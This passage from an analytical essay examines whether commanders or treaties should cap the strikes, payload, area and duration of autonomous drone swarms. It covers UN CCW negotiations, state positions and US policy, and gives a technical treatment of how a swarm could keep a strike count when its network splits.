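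The profiles themselves may be unjust. In signature strikes, drone crews have attacked groups of men whose identities they did not know but whose characteristics they associated with terrorism. Critics say the categories behind these strikes weakened the protection of civilian men of military age. Human crews were involved before and during every strike, whereas a swarm would apply its profile without a crew.

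Responsibility is another problem. Devitt's advance control directive would name an accountable commander, but naming a commander does not give that person control over each death. Verbruggen asks whether it is fair to blame an operator who is struggling to control the weapon, and warns that directing many networked machines at once may weaken the operator's sense of responsibility.

Brehm's note warns that even area limits can put civilians at risk. Commanders can reduce mistakes by clearing civilians from a zone and confining the weapon to it, much as armies fence minefields. But people who stay behind, perhaps because they are too old or ill to leave, may then have to show that they are not targets. The law instead requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian.

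One reply is that ordinary weapons aren't aimed at particular individuals either. A commander who shells a trench doesn't know which soldiers will die. This weakens the objection, since few of its supporters would condemn all artillery, but doesn't refute it. The commander chose that trench for a reason, while the swarm strikes wherever someone's features match a pattern.

A better reply concedes the point and takes people out of the target profiles, as the Red Cross proposes. The swarm might then be allowed ten strikes on armoured vehicles and none on people. Vehicles have crews, though, and a machine would still determine which crews die. Brehm accepts that anti-materiel use may be justifiable in limited circumstances but insists that a ban on targeting people is not enough. The ban would stop machines from targeting people by profile, but the remaining weapons would still need caps to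 limit the harm from strikes that remain lawful.

### What campaigners want to ban

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, calls for new international law to ensure human control over force and for a treaty banning killer robots. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer notes that a duty to keep meaningful human control and a ban on autonomous weapons can be seen as two aspects of the same thing, but treats them as different approaches. A ban forbids a class of weapon, whereas a duty of control governs how people use force, whatever the weapon.

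Observers describe the campaign's aims differently. Kallenborn writes in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* (2021) that groups such as Stop Killer Robots want to ban all autonomous weapons. An article in Asia Times describes a proposal that governments and advocacy groups have developed over the past decade. States would prohibit weapons that target people directly or are too unpredictable for meaningful human control, and would strictly regulate the rest.

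The two-part proposal would ban any swarm that hunts soldiers, even one capped at a single strike, and any swarm whose collective behaviour nobody could foresee. A predictable swarm that attacks only air-defence radars could remain legal, subject to limits on its use. Under this version of a ban, operator limits would therefore apply only to weapons that neither prohibition covers.

States already have special rules for weapons aimed at people. They have banned exploding bullets, blinding lasers and, under the Ottawa Convention, anti-personnel mines, while anti-vehicle mines remain in use. According to Brehm, a 2019 German army position paper would have limited a ban on autonomous weapons to certain lethal anti-personnel systems. Brehm rejects that as too narrow, partly because a weapon aimed at a building can kill everyone inside.

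Support for action is broad but unspecific. Asia Times reports that 156 states voted in November 2025 for a UN General Assembly resolution on the "serious challenges and concerns" that autonomous weapons raise. A vote for that wording doesn't commit a state to a total ban. Human Rights Watch counted about thirty states that had endorsed one by 2021.

Other writers prefer regulation on practical grounds. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, takes as its model the 1996 protocol that regulates landmines rather than the Ottawa ban, and argues that regulation would probably do more to make autonomous weapons comply with the law. Paul Scharre argues in a *Foreign Affairs* article, excerpted by the American think tank CNAS (2024), that many practical rules could reduce the worst dangers even if a complete ban is unrealistic. Both arguments concern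 what states would accept and obey, so neither shows that a machine may rightly select people to kill.

### Killing at scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks both sides have spent too much time on accuracy. He argues in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that the larger danger is that autonomy removes the need for a person behind each weapon. Killing thousands of people with rifles takes many soldiers, but someone with autonomous drones can launch more attacks just by buying more drones. In a scenario Russell calls speculative, factories cheaply produce armed quadcopters so small that a shipping container holds a million of them, and someone launches them all at once.

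A swarm might kill only the men of a city, or only the members of one ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. A conflict could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

Human control limits the scale of an attack because attention is scarce. If a person must spend five minutes on each strike, a hundred operators need more than eight hours to carry out 10,000 strikes. If nobody has to attend to individual strikes, one person can order all 10,000, and a software cap set at that number would not slow the attack.

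Kallenborn (2020) argues in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, because they could cause mass casualties and cannot adequately tell civilians from soldiers. A massive swarm would probably need full autonomy, since people could not direct so many units. Kallenborn expects such swarms to be effective against unprotected targets but a poor strategic deterrent, because many defences are available.

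Mass killing by swarms is still a forecast, and the evidence for it so far is thin. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn illustrates how easily numbers grow with Intel's light shows, which went from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. Those drones flew unarmed and unopposed, and light shows are at best a borderline case of swarming. Examples from combat are much smaller. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. The forecast relies more on cheap production than on any scientific breakthrough.

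Scharre expects defences to improve as the threat grows, because more people will have reason to invest in them. Russell replies in the same Breaking Defense article that mass production is the real barrier. No agency could find everyone who builds a few drones, but a treaty could stop open manufacture, and inspectors like those under the chemical weapons treaty could look for secret factories. Russell fears that without a ban, lethal swarms could become as easy to obtain as assault rifles.

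Operator limits are weakest against a deliberate massacre, because they restrain only operators who accept them. A government planning one would set the cap as high as it liked. Supporters of limits can fairly reply that every rule on the use of weapons has this weakness, and that they never meant caps to replace controls on production and sale. A ban also needs enforcement, but inspectors can look for banned weapons in factories, before anyone has chosen a target.

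Kallenborn's proposals rely on such controls rather than a maximum swarm size. The 2020 article urges the United States to treat these swarms as weapons of mass destruction, extend export controls to them and build norms against their use. The Brookings article suggests a treaty focused on anti-personnel weapons that use machine learning, or tiered restrictions based on how likely a weapon is to err and how badly civilians would suffer. In the podcast, Kallenborn suggests extending UN Security Council resolution 1540, which obliges states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, likewise offers non-proliferation as an alternative to an outright ban, since the major powers will not agree to give up militarily important technology.

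### A ceiling or a floor on payload

A cap on each drone's payload protects bystanders but may encourage larger numbers of light drones, because the same stock of explosive then arms more of them. For example, 80 kg of explosive can arm 40 one-way drones with 2 kg each or 400 with 200 g each. The smaller charges produce weaker blasts, but the swarm can attack ten times as many targets.

This is why some of the people most worried about scale have considered a minimum payload instead. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark brought together advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons at his house in Boston. Russell recalls that the group seemed to be making no progress until it discussed compromises. One was a limited ban that would rule out small anti-personnel weapons by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. In the 2021 podcast Russell mentioned 5 kg and 20 kg as possible thresholds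 but didn't settle on either, and Kallenborn agreed with the general idea. The precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced exploding projectiles lighter than 400 g.

| | Payload ceiling | Payload floor |
|---|---|---|
| Who would set it | A commander, for one mission | States, by treaty |
| Main purpose | Less harm from each strike | No mass production of small anti-personnel drones |
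| What it still allows | Large numbers of light drones | Heavier weapons, in any number |
| Likely side effect | Smaller, cheaper designs | More danger to bystanders from each strike |

A maximum payload set by a commander can conflict with a minimum set by treaty. A commander who limits each drone to a 2 kg charge to protect an apartment block would break a treaty with a 5 kg minimum. The two limits are compatible only if the maximum is higher than the minimum, for example with charges between 5 kg and 10 kg, but then nobody could lawfully use the smaller charge that might be safest for the residents. The minimum would also have to apply to each munition rather than to a drone's whole load. Otherwise a drone could meet it by carrying many small munitions, a problem that the Convention on Cluster Munitions avoids by applying its weight limits to each submunition.

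Russell considers a minimum size for autonomous weapons better than nothing but far from ideal. It would let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, which might persuade them to accept it. But it would also imply that machines may decide whom to kill as long as they are large enough. Russell expects manufacturers to keep pressing for smaller weapons and a black market to emerge. He thinks a total ban would be easier to defend because its moral principle is simpler.

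Supporters of payload caps can avoid much of the problem by capping the number of drones first. If a commander may launch only forty, cutting each charge from 2 kg to 200 g reduces the total from 80 kg to 8 kg, while the maximum stays at forty strikes. This works if the commander obeys both caps, but it does not stop a factory from making a million light drones for other buyers.

A ban on targeting people would close part of that gap, since it would remove the main lawful use for very small armed drones and with it much of the reason to mass-produce them. But it would be harder to verify than a floor, because an inspector can weigh an explosive charge and can't tell from the outside of a drone which target profiles somebody will later load.

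## The case for leaving limits to commanders

Opponents of fixed limits argue that the commander, who knows the mission and answers for the attack, should choose a swarm's limits, and that a treaty written years earlier can't set them well. They don't usually argue that a swarm should fly without any limits. Governments have made parts of this case in the UN talks, and other parts follow from how caps work.

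### What a fixed number would get wrong

IHL already governs every attack, whatever the weapon, and its proportionality test doesn't depend on the number of strikes. Forty strikes on radars on an uninhabited island may be lawful, while a single strike on a truck beside a full shelter may not be. A rule that capped every swarm at ten strikes would forbid thirty of the radar strikes but wouldn't prevent the strike on the truck. It could even do harm if commanders came to see the cap as permission to carry out ten strikes.

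The Red Cross draws a different conclusion from the same law, because it holds that nobody can judge an autonomous attack without strict limits. If that is right, a rule requiring limits only spells out a duty that commanders already have, and adds little burden for those who obey the law. The United States has a more technical worry about spelling out duties. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the expert group's session on 3 September, the American delegate wants the draft to state existing law accurately and to mark whatever is not law. States have joined different treaties, so a sentence that restates one country's duty may look like a new duty for another.

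The right cap also varies with the mission. Suppose a treaty allows ten engagements, and a ship releases a defensive swarm against sixty incoming drones. Even if every engagement succeeds, fifty drones keep coming. The same cap would be generous for an attack on three trucks in a town. An exception for defence would let the ship's swarm engage all sixty drones, but the drafters would then have to decide whether the exception covers a swarm that hunts missile launchers beyond the front line.

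A cap per swarm would also be easy to get around. A commander who wants forty strikes could launch four swarms with ten permitted strikes each. A cap per operation avoids this but depends on where one operation ends and the next begins, and the commander has considerable influence over that.

### What a low cap costs

Armed forces want swarms partly because they expect to lose many of the drones. Suppose each drone attacking a depot has an 80% chance of being stopped, independently of the others. If forty attack, eight get through on average, and the chance that none does is about one in 7,500. If a rule allows only ten, two get through on average, and the chance that none does rises to about 11%.

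The loss can be steeper when the defender has a fixed stock of interceptors. If the defender can stop exactly thirty drones, ten drones from a swarm of forty will get through, but none will if the swarm is cut by a quarter to thirty.

This is a strong argument against a low cap on units, but a weaker one against a cap on engagements, which still allows spare drones. Much depends on whether failed attempts count towards the cap. If they do, and the defences again stop 80%, ten permitted engagements produce only two hits on average. A commander who needs ten hits would have to launch fifty drones and permit fifty engagements. If the defences then turned out to be abandoned, the swarm could make fifty hits, so a cap that allows for heavy losses restrains a swarm least when it meets no defences.

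An adversary may also ignore the rule. A state that keeps to ten strikes per operation could face an enemy that allows two hundred, and outsiders would struggle to detect the difference before an attack. This objection is strongest against limits that rivals accept as a bargain, each giving up some firepower because the other does, and weaker against limits meant to protect civilians. A commander's duty to spare civilians doesn't lapse when the enemy breaks the law, and the enemy's behaviour doesn't make a swarm's effects any easier to foresee.

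### Commanding the whole swarm

The military argument for flexibility concerns how commanders control a swarm as well as how large it is. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) argues that as a swarm grows, human control must shift from individual members to the whole swarm. A commander might write a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it, set only a task such as finding enemy targets, or change the swarm's goals in flight. Several people could also share the work, with one monitoring the vehicles' condition, another setting goals and a third approving high-risk actions such as the use of force.

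No single command arrangement suits every mission. Scharre lists competing considerations, including how much the commander knows beforehand, how quickly the situation changes, how good the radio links are and how bad a failure would be. Central planning may reach a good solution sooner but needs more bandwidth, and detailed orders can fail when the battlefield changes. A decentralised swarm reacts faster but is harder to predict. Scharre thinks the best swarm would switch between arrangements during a mission, using bandwidth when it is available and deciding locally when it is not.

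If even the method of command ought to change in mid-flight, a treaty is a poor place to prescribe it. But a collective cap fits this approach well. "No more than ten strikes" applies to the whole swarm and leaves the drones to divide the strikes among themselves. A rule that made a person direct each drone would conflict with Scharre's approach. Scharre does not oppose rules in general, and has since argued that practical ones could reduce the worst dangers of autonomous weapons.

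Scharre's historical example also shows a danger in relying on broad intent. When the airdrop over Normandy in 1944 scattered Allied paratroopers, the detailed plans collapsed, but small groups acting on simple guidance proved nearly impossible for the Germans to counter. The guidance Scharre imagines is to run towards gunfire and shoot anyone in different clothes. A paratrooper following it could still recognise a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender, but for a drone it would be a very crude target profile for people.

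### The American, Russian and Turkish positions

The United States, Russia and Türkiye all hold that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and none of them wanted the expert group's text to become a treaty in 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Washington favoured something closer to guidelines, and that Russia, India and Türkiye supported this. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the US position had hardened over the previous six months.

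In their own statements, the three governments differ in their reasons and in how much room they leave for limits. The American delegation spoke a week after the expert group finished, at a meeting to prepare the November review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, the delegation praised the group's paragraphs on control and human judgement. It asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies and which specific measures states should take to support compliance. It also proposed expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Limits on area or strikes could be among those measures, so the American position rules out very little in substance.

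Russia's delegate told the same meeting that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate said human control was important, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Russia also said autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm in war, though its statement offered no evidence for this.

On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and should not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it wanted wording such as "must" to reflect only the obligations that each state already has. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and was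 the most explicit of the three about the outcome it wanted to avoid.

Yet the Turkish statement comes closest to describing operator limits. Türkiye accepted a paragraph on mission parameters on the understanding that weapons could still act autonomously within parameters a human had already authorised. A swarm authorised to make ten strikes in one depot within one hour fits that description. Türkiye opposed a legal duty to set such limits, but raised no objection in its statement to commanders setting them.

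Austria gave the main reply at the preparatory meeting, warning that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. If each state decides what counts as control, one may require a cap on strikes and another may accept a general instruction to attack. They would then have no agreed standard for criticising each other.

### Limits in American policy

American policy shows how a government can require limits without fixing their size. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testing must show that the weapon completes engagements within a time frame and area that match what the commander and operator intended, and within other relevant constraints. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement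 or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version of this rule covered only the time frame.

Suppose a commander gives a swarm one hour to attack trucks in one depot. Under the directive, any drone that can't complete its attack within the hour must break off or check with the operator. If jamming has cut the link, it has to break off. The directive doesn't specify how long the attack may last or how large an area it may cover. A commander could add a cap of ten strikes, but the directive doesn't require one, and it doesn't limit units or payload.

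The rule therefore requires the weapon to behave as the commander intends, but lets the commander decide what that behaviour should be. This fits the case for flexibility, but it also means that a badly chosen limit can satisfy the directive just as a good one can.

The directive is national policy, so a president can have it rewritten without consulting other states. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days. According to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the administration had not published a new version by the end of September. The order alone doesn't show whether the rules on time and area will become tighter or looser.

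### What happened to the UN clause on limits

The expert group had been drafting a limits clause of its own. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024, and delegations revised it over the next two and a half years. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states backing the text as a basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

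In paragraph III.7.B of the 18 December 2025 version of its text, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) proposes that states ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. One way to do this is to restrict the scale of the operation, including target types, duration, geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". The last phrase covers only engagements that the weapon undertakes by itself, so strikes that a person approves one by one would apparently not count towards the limit. The paragraph doesn't mention units or payload, although a limit on "scale" could arguably cover both.

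The clause is also much more flexible than its critics' arguments might suggest. It uses "should", sets no number, and is part of a list of measures to ensure "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. The next paragraph, III.7.C, would keep the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. Together, the two paragraphs come close to an operator limit.

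The chair issued another rolling text on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The limits were still under discussion when the group met for its last session. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urges states to keep the restrictions in paragraph 36 on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements. The ICRC also asked states to keep the paragraph's detailed measures, which it valued as practical guidance on how people should exercise control. The June text presumably had such limits too, since the drafts before and after it did.

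On 3 September the chair circulated a revision and sent the paragraphs on human control to informal talks that evening. He described one measure in the revision as essentially the language of the group's 2023 report with some clarification. He may have meant the clause on limits, since that report had already mentioned some of those limits.

Much of the text changed on the last day. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, describes about fifteen hours of American and Russian amendments made off camera. The two delegations deleted requirements that weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to verify targets before a strike. The article doesn't mention the limits on scale or engagements, but it doesn't list every deletion.

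The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus that night. Delegates gave differing accounts of it the following week. Panama regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, which is close to how the ICRC described the guidance it wanted to save. France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters among the missing elements, so the rule in III.7.C was probably removed. But the chair said the report still specified how people exercise control and named relevant measures, and Italy described it similarly.

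These statements show that some of the practical guidance disappeared, but not whether that included the limits on target type, duration, area and number of engagements. It would therefore be unsafe to say that the convention's 128 parties have agreed to a cap on engagements. Even if the limits survived, the report creates no legal duty to follow them.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report then went to the review conference in November 2026, where a majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that proposal was weakened over the final days. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and then "an instrument". At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and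 restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that wording, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been deleted.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to doing so. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, still defended the result as a significant step forward.

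Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate may matter as much for operator limits as losing the verb. A mandate to draft prohibitions and restrictions would have given supporters of caps a strong case for including them in the text. Under the agreed mandate, supporters can still propose caps, but any party can block them. Until the group finishes, and perhaps afterwards, commanders and governments will keep choosing most of these limits themselves, within existing law.

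### A duty to set limits without a fixed number

Supporters of limits can accept much of the case for flexibility and still ask for a rule that requires limits on every mission but leaves their size to the commander. The December clause takes this form, and the proposals by the Red Cross and Article 36 don't fix a universal number of strikes either. The objections to a single number therefore don't apply to what the main advocates of limits have proposed.

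Under such a duty, the commander of the defensive swarm could permit sixty engagements, and the commander attacking three trucks could permit three. A force that expects heavy losses could launch forty drones and choose a limit to match. The duty would still prevent a commander from launching a swarm with no limit on strikes because nobody had thought to set one. It would also give a legal adviser a definite number to question before launch.

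This reply resolves only part of the disagreement. Russia would still want states to choose their own methods of control, and Türkiye would still oppose a binding text, even one that left every number open. Both object to international law deciding how commanders exercise control, and making the numbers flexible wouldn't change that. Supporters have to argue that a common duty is worth having because national policies differ and a government can change its own at will.

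A duty to set a cap that doesn't specify a number also leaves a gap, since a commander could comply by entering 10,000. The December text would narrow that gap through III.2, which separately bans the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. A cap too large for anyone to judge its consequences would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Governments could also require a more senior commander to approve any cap above a certain number of strikes. The ship's captain might then have standing permission for sixty engagements against incoming drones at sea, while an officer who wanted sixty strikes in a town would first have to justify them to a superior.

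## Can a swarm keep count of its own strikes?

A legal duty to set a cap achieves little if the swarm can't keep to it. Whether it can depends largely on whether the drones need to hear from one another to do so, because in battle they often can't. Verbruggen concludes from research on swarm robotics that nobody can expect reliable communication with every unit in most situations. Live updates from a large swarm take a lot of bandwidth, and sending them through a leader causes delay.

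A drone that loses its link can still keep to per-unit limits, because it needs only its own clock, navigation equipment and payload to do so, but a cap on the swarm's total strikes requires a shared count.

A central controller, several squad leaders or every drone could keep the count of strikes. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, an operator's commands can also go to any of these. A central controller would approve each strike, while squad leaders could each manage a share of the total. If every drone kept its own count, each would add one whenever it received a report of a strike. Verbruggen notes that decentralised swarms cope best with disrupted communications but that their units act on local information. These swarms are therefore the least likely to have an accurate total under jamming.

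### A swarm that splits in two

Suppose an operator launches forty one-way drones with permission for ten strikes in total, and each drone keeps a copy of the count. After four strikes, jamming splits the remaining thirty-six drones into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each group's count shows six strikes left. If both groups use them all, the swarm makes 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 strikes, although no drone's count exceeds ten.

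More generally, let K be the cap, s the number of strikes before the split and g the number of groups. As long as the munitions last, the total can reach:

s + g × (K − s)

A swarm can exceed its cap by more if it splits early than if it splits late. If it divides into two groups before its first strike, they can make twenty strikes between them. If it splits into three groups after four strikes, the total can reach twenty-two. If jamming instead isolates all thirty-six remaining drones, each has permission to use its only charge, and the total can reach forty, the same as with no cap.

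A cap on distinct targets may hold better than a cap on engagements when a swarm splits. If the commander has named ten trucks, both groups have the same list and can't attack an eleventh, though they may both strike the same truck and exceed ten engagements. If the commander has permitted "any ten trucks", the groups can choose different ones and together attack more than ten.

Putting the count in a central controller doesn't solve the problem, because drones that lose contact with it can't get approval. If the swarm has a rule for replacing a lost leader, those drones will switch to a new one, and the swarm will then have two leaders, each able to authorize six engagements.

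No method of sharing the count can guarantee every drone an up-to-date answer every time it asks if the swarm loses messages. In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), the computer scientists Gilbert and Lynch proved that when a network loses messages, its computers can't guarantee both to answer every request (availability) and to give the latest value every time (consistency). In their proof, the computers are split into two groups, and every message between the groups is lost. A user changes a value in one group, and another user then asks the other group for it. If that group answers at all, it has to give the old value, because it has received the same messages as if nothing had changed. If a swarm is split in this way, one group can make the fifth strike while the other group's count still shows four.

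Clocks help only a little. A computer without a clock can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one, but if it has a clock and the maximum delay is known, it can treat a message as lost after a set wait. This would warn a drone that its count may be out of date, but wouldn't give it the true count. Gilbert and Lynch show that clocks don't remove the choice between the two guarantees.

Their result was about web services, so applying it to swarms is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the proof needs only two groups, a shared value and lost messages. When its drones can't confirm the count, a swarm can either stop striking, which gives up availability, or keep striking on a count that may be wrong, which gives up consistency and means the cap may fail.

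Some databases give up only some availability by requiring a minimum number of computers, called a quorum, to agree before they act. A swarm could likewise let a group continue only if it contains at least twenty-one of the original forty drones. Two groups can't both be that large, so only one could keep striking and the total would stay within ten. But if the thirty-six drones split into two groups of eighteen, neither could strike. Once the swarm has lost or used twenty drones, no group can reach twenty-one, so the spare drones meant to make up for losses are useless.

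### Handing out permissions before launch

A swarm can stay within a cap of ten strikes without anyone knowing the running total during the flight. Before launch, the operator can give ten of the forty drones one single-use permission each, and each drone then checks only whether it still holds one. The total can't exceed ten however the swarm splits. If it splits after four strikes, with four of the remaining permissions in one group and two in the other, the groups can make at most six more strikes.

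Database engineers have used this idea for decades. In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil borrowed the term "escrow" from banking, where it means setting aside part of an account for a particular purpose. A program reserves a quantity in advance, and the database guarantees that the program can use it later, whatever other programs do. O'Neil argued that this would make shared transactions feasible even with delayed messages and occasional disconnections.

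Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, developed the idea into a "bounded counter". In their example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights to subtract one. If three data centres receive ten rights each, each can use its own without contacting the others, and the counter can't fall below 10. The overview *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) explains that this works as long as the rights given out never exceed the total available.

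Balegas and colleagues tested their design in three Amazon data centres in the United States and Europe. Programs repeatedly subtracted from a counter that started at 6,000. With an ordinary counter, each program checked that the value was above the limit before subtracting, but other programs could change the value between the check and the subtraction. As a result, the programs made more subtractions than the limit allowed, and the excess grew with the number of programs. With the bounded counter, the programs stayed within the limit.

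The ordinary counter failed even though the network hadn't split, and a swarm could exceed its strike limit in the same way. If the limit is ten, the count stands at nine, and two drones strike within the same second, before either report arrives, the total is eleven.

Keeping the exact value in a single data centre also protected the limit, but in another test of that arrangement, half of all attempts failed with 100 clients and 90% with 200, because simultaneous updates collided. A leader drone that has to approve every strike might have a similar problem, although the failure rates are specific to that database.

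None of this work concerns weapons, so applying it to a swarm is again an inference. The main drawback of fixed permissions is that they tie strikes to particular drones. Suppose defenders stop half of the forty drones, regardless of which ones hold permissions. On average, five of the ten permissions are lost, and only five of the twenty surviving drones are authorized to strike. With a working shared count, the twenty survivors could still make all ten strikes.

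Drones can reduce this waste by passing permissions to one another, for instance when one is running low on battery, but only while they are in contact. Bounded counters allow such transfers. The sender deducts the permission before the recipient can use it, so a lost message leaves the permission unused but never creates a second copy. In the system that Balegas and colleagues built, a data centre running short of permissions asked one with more for a share, and the donor never gave away more than half of its own.

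The method also assumes that each holder keeps a record of the permissions it has used. A data centre keeps several copies of its records, but a small drone may not. If a reusable drone with four munitions restarts in flight and loses its record of a used permission, it could use that permission to strike again. Arming only ten drones, with one munition each, is the physical version of the same method. It doesn't depend on stored records, but drones can't transfer munitions by radio as they can permissions.

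### When a drone goes silent

A drone that has stopped transmitting may still be able to strike, so reissuing its permission could take the swarm over its limit. In a bounded counter, engineers can recover the rights of a data centre that has failed for good, because the counter records who owned them. If the centre is only out of reach, its rights stay frozen until it returns. People can usually find out whether a data centre still exists, but it's much harder to find out what has happened to a drone behind enemy lines.

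A silent drone may have crashed, destroyed itself in a successful strike, or flown behind a hill still holding its permission. If the two groups in the example reissue each other's permissions, each group has six again and the total can reach sixteen, as it would with an unreliable shared count.

An expiry time can stop a drone from using a permission late, but it doesn't show whether the drone has already used it. If a permission expires at noon and the drone's clock is accurate, the drone can't use it at one o'clock, but it may have used it at 11:55 without anyone receiving the report. Reissuing the permission is safe only if there is evidence that the drone didn't strike, such as its return with the munition still on board.

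The default matters most when a drone can't confirm that it still has authority to strike. For the swarm that splits after four strikes, the options compare as follows.

| Default after the split | Highest possible total | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups continue on the shared count | 16 | The cap fails |
| Both groups stop | 4 | Jamming can end the attack |
| Only a group of at least 21 drones continues | 10 | After heavy losses, nobody can strike |
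| Each drone uses only a permission it already holds | 10 | Permissions on lost drones go unused |
| Each group reissues the permissions of silent drones | 16 | The cap fails |

When a swarm attacks ground targets near civilians, the best default is for drones to use only the permissions they already hold. This keeps the cap without letting the enemy stop every strike by jamming. For a ship defending itself against sixty drones, too few strikes are more dangerous than too many, at least over empty sea. Even there, the commander can load extra permissions instead of letting drones continue on an unreliable count, so a person still sets the maximum.

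The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. These weapons are meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. If communications failed or degraded, they were not allowed to select and engage new targets by themselves, but a drone could still hit a truck that an operator had already chosen. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive's 2023 version again lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure.

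A rule for stopping the swarm also has to specify what each weapon physically does next. A drone with enough battery can return or land, but a gliding bomb has to come down somewhere. Mission planners have to choose that place in advance, and the default action has to work without any message from outside.

### What happened in the Golden Horde test

A US Air Force test in December 2020 unintentionally showed such a fallback in use. The Golden Horde programme was developing bombs that communicate with each other after release. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs on 15 December. *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021), an Air Force story about the same test, gives the date as 13 December and the place as White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

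The bombs quickly made contact with each other, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. Under rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, the jammer was not the highest-priority target. The bombs' software then identified the two highest-priority targets. But because of what AFRL calls an "improper weapon software load", the guidance commands never reached the navigation system. Without the new target locations, the bombs hit a "fail-safe target location".

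Verbruggen (2021) sums this up in *Drone swarms* by saying that the mission failed because "the wrong target was bombed". In both accounts, the bombs missed their intended targets. But Verbruggen's wording could suggest that the software picked the wrong target, while the Air Force says that the software chose correctly, the bombs failed to carry out that choice, and a fallback followed. The laboratory had an interest in presenting the test well and called it an important step, but it also admitted an embarrassing mistake, and its account is the more informative of the two.

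The test is weak evidence about whether a swarm can keep count, because it involved only two bombs, they stayed in contact, and the laboratory mentions no cap on strikes. It is better evidence that a command can fail to arrive even when it only has to travel between two parts of the same weapon. If a counter has to send an order to stop after ten strikes, a similar fault could let the strikes continue. A release mechanism that stays locked until it receives a valid permission avoids this danger, because a missing message prevents a strike.

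Engineers corrected the software and checked it in simulations that included real hardware. AFRL (2021) reports that in the second test, on 19 February 2021, four bombs identified a target that appeared during the mission, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times.

### Limits across several swarms

The final Golden Horde test, on 25 May 2021, illustrates how a swarm's boundary can change in flight. One F-16 released four bombs while another released two, and all six joined a single network, according to AFRL (2021). A ground station then directed them to a new high-priority target. If the bombs from each aircraft count as a swarm, two swarms had become one. The merger couldn't increase the number of strikes, because each bomb could strike only once.

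With larger swarms, a merger makes a per-swarm strike cap ambiguous. Suppose two swarms are each permitted ten strikes, and they merge after making four and seven. If the merged swarm keeps both allowances, it has nine strikes left. If it falls under a single cap of ten, its eleven strikes already exceed the cap and it must stop. If the software treats it as a new swarm with ten fresh strikes, the total can reach twenty-one. The commander has to decide before launch which rule applies.

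Groups that split and later rejoin also have to combine their counts. Suppose a swarm splits after four strikes, then one group makes three more and the other makes two. Their counts are now seven and six, but the true total is nine. Taking the larger count would miss two strikes, and adding them would count the first four twice. The bounded counter avoids both errors by keeping a separate entry for each holder and taking the higher of the two figures for each entry. In a swarm, each drone would have its own entry, so a strike reported by several drones would still count once.

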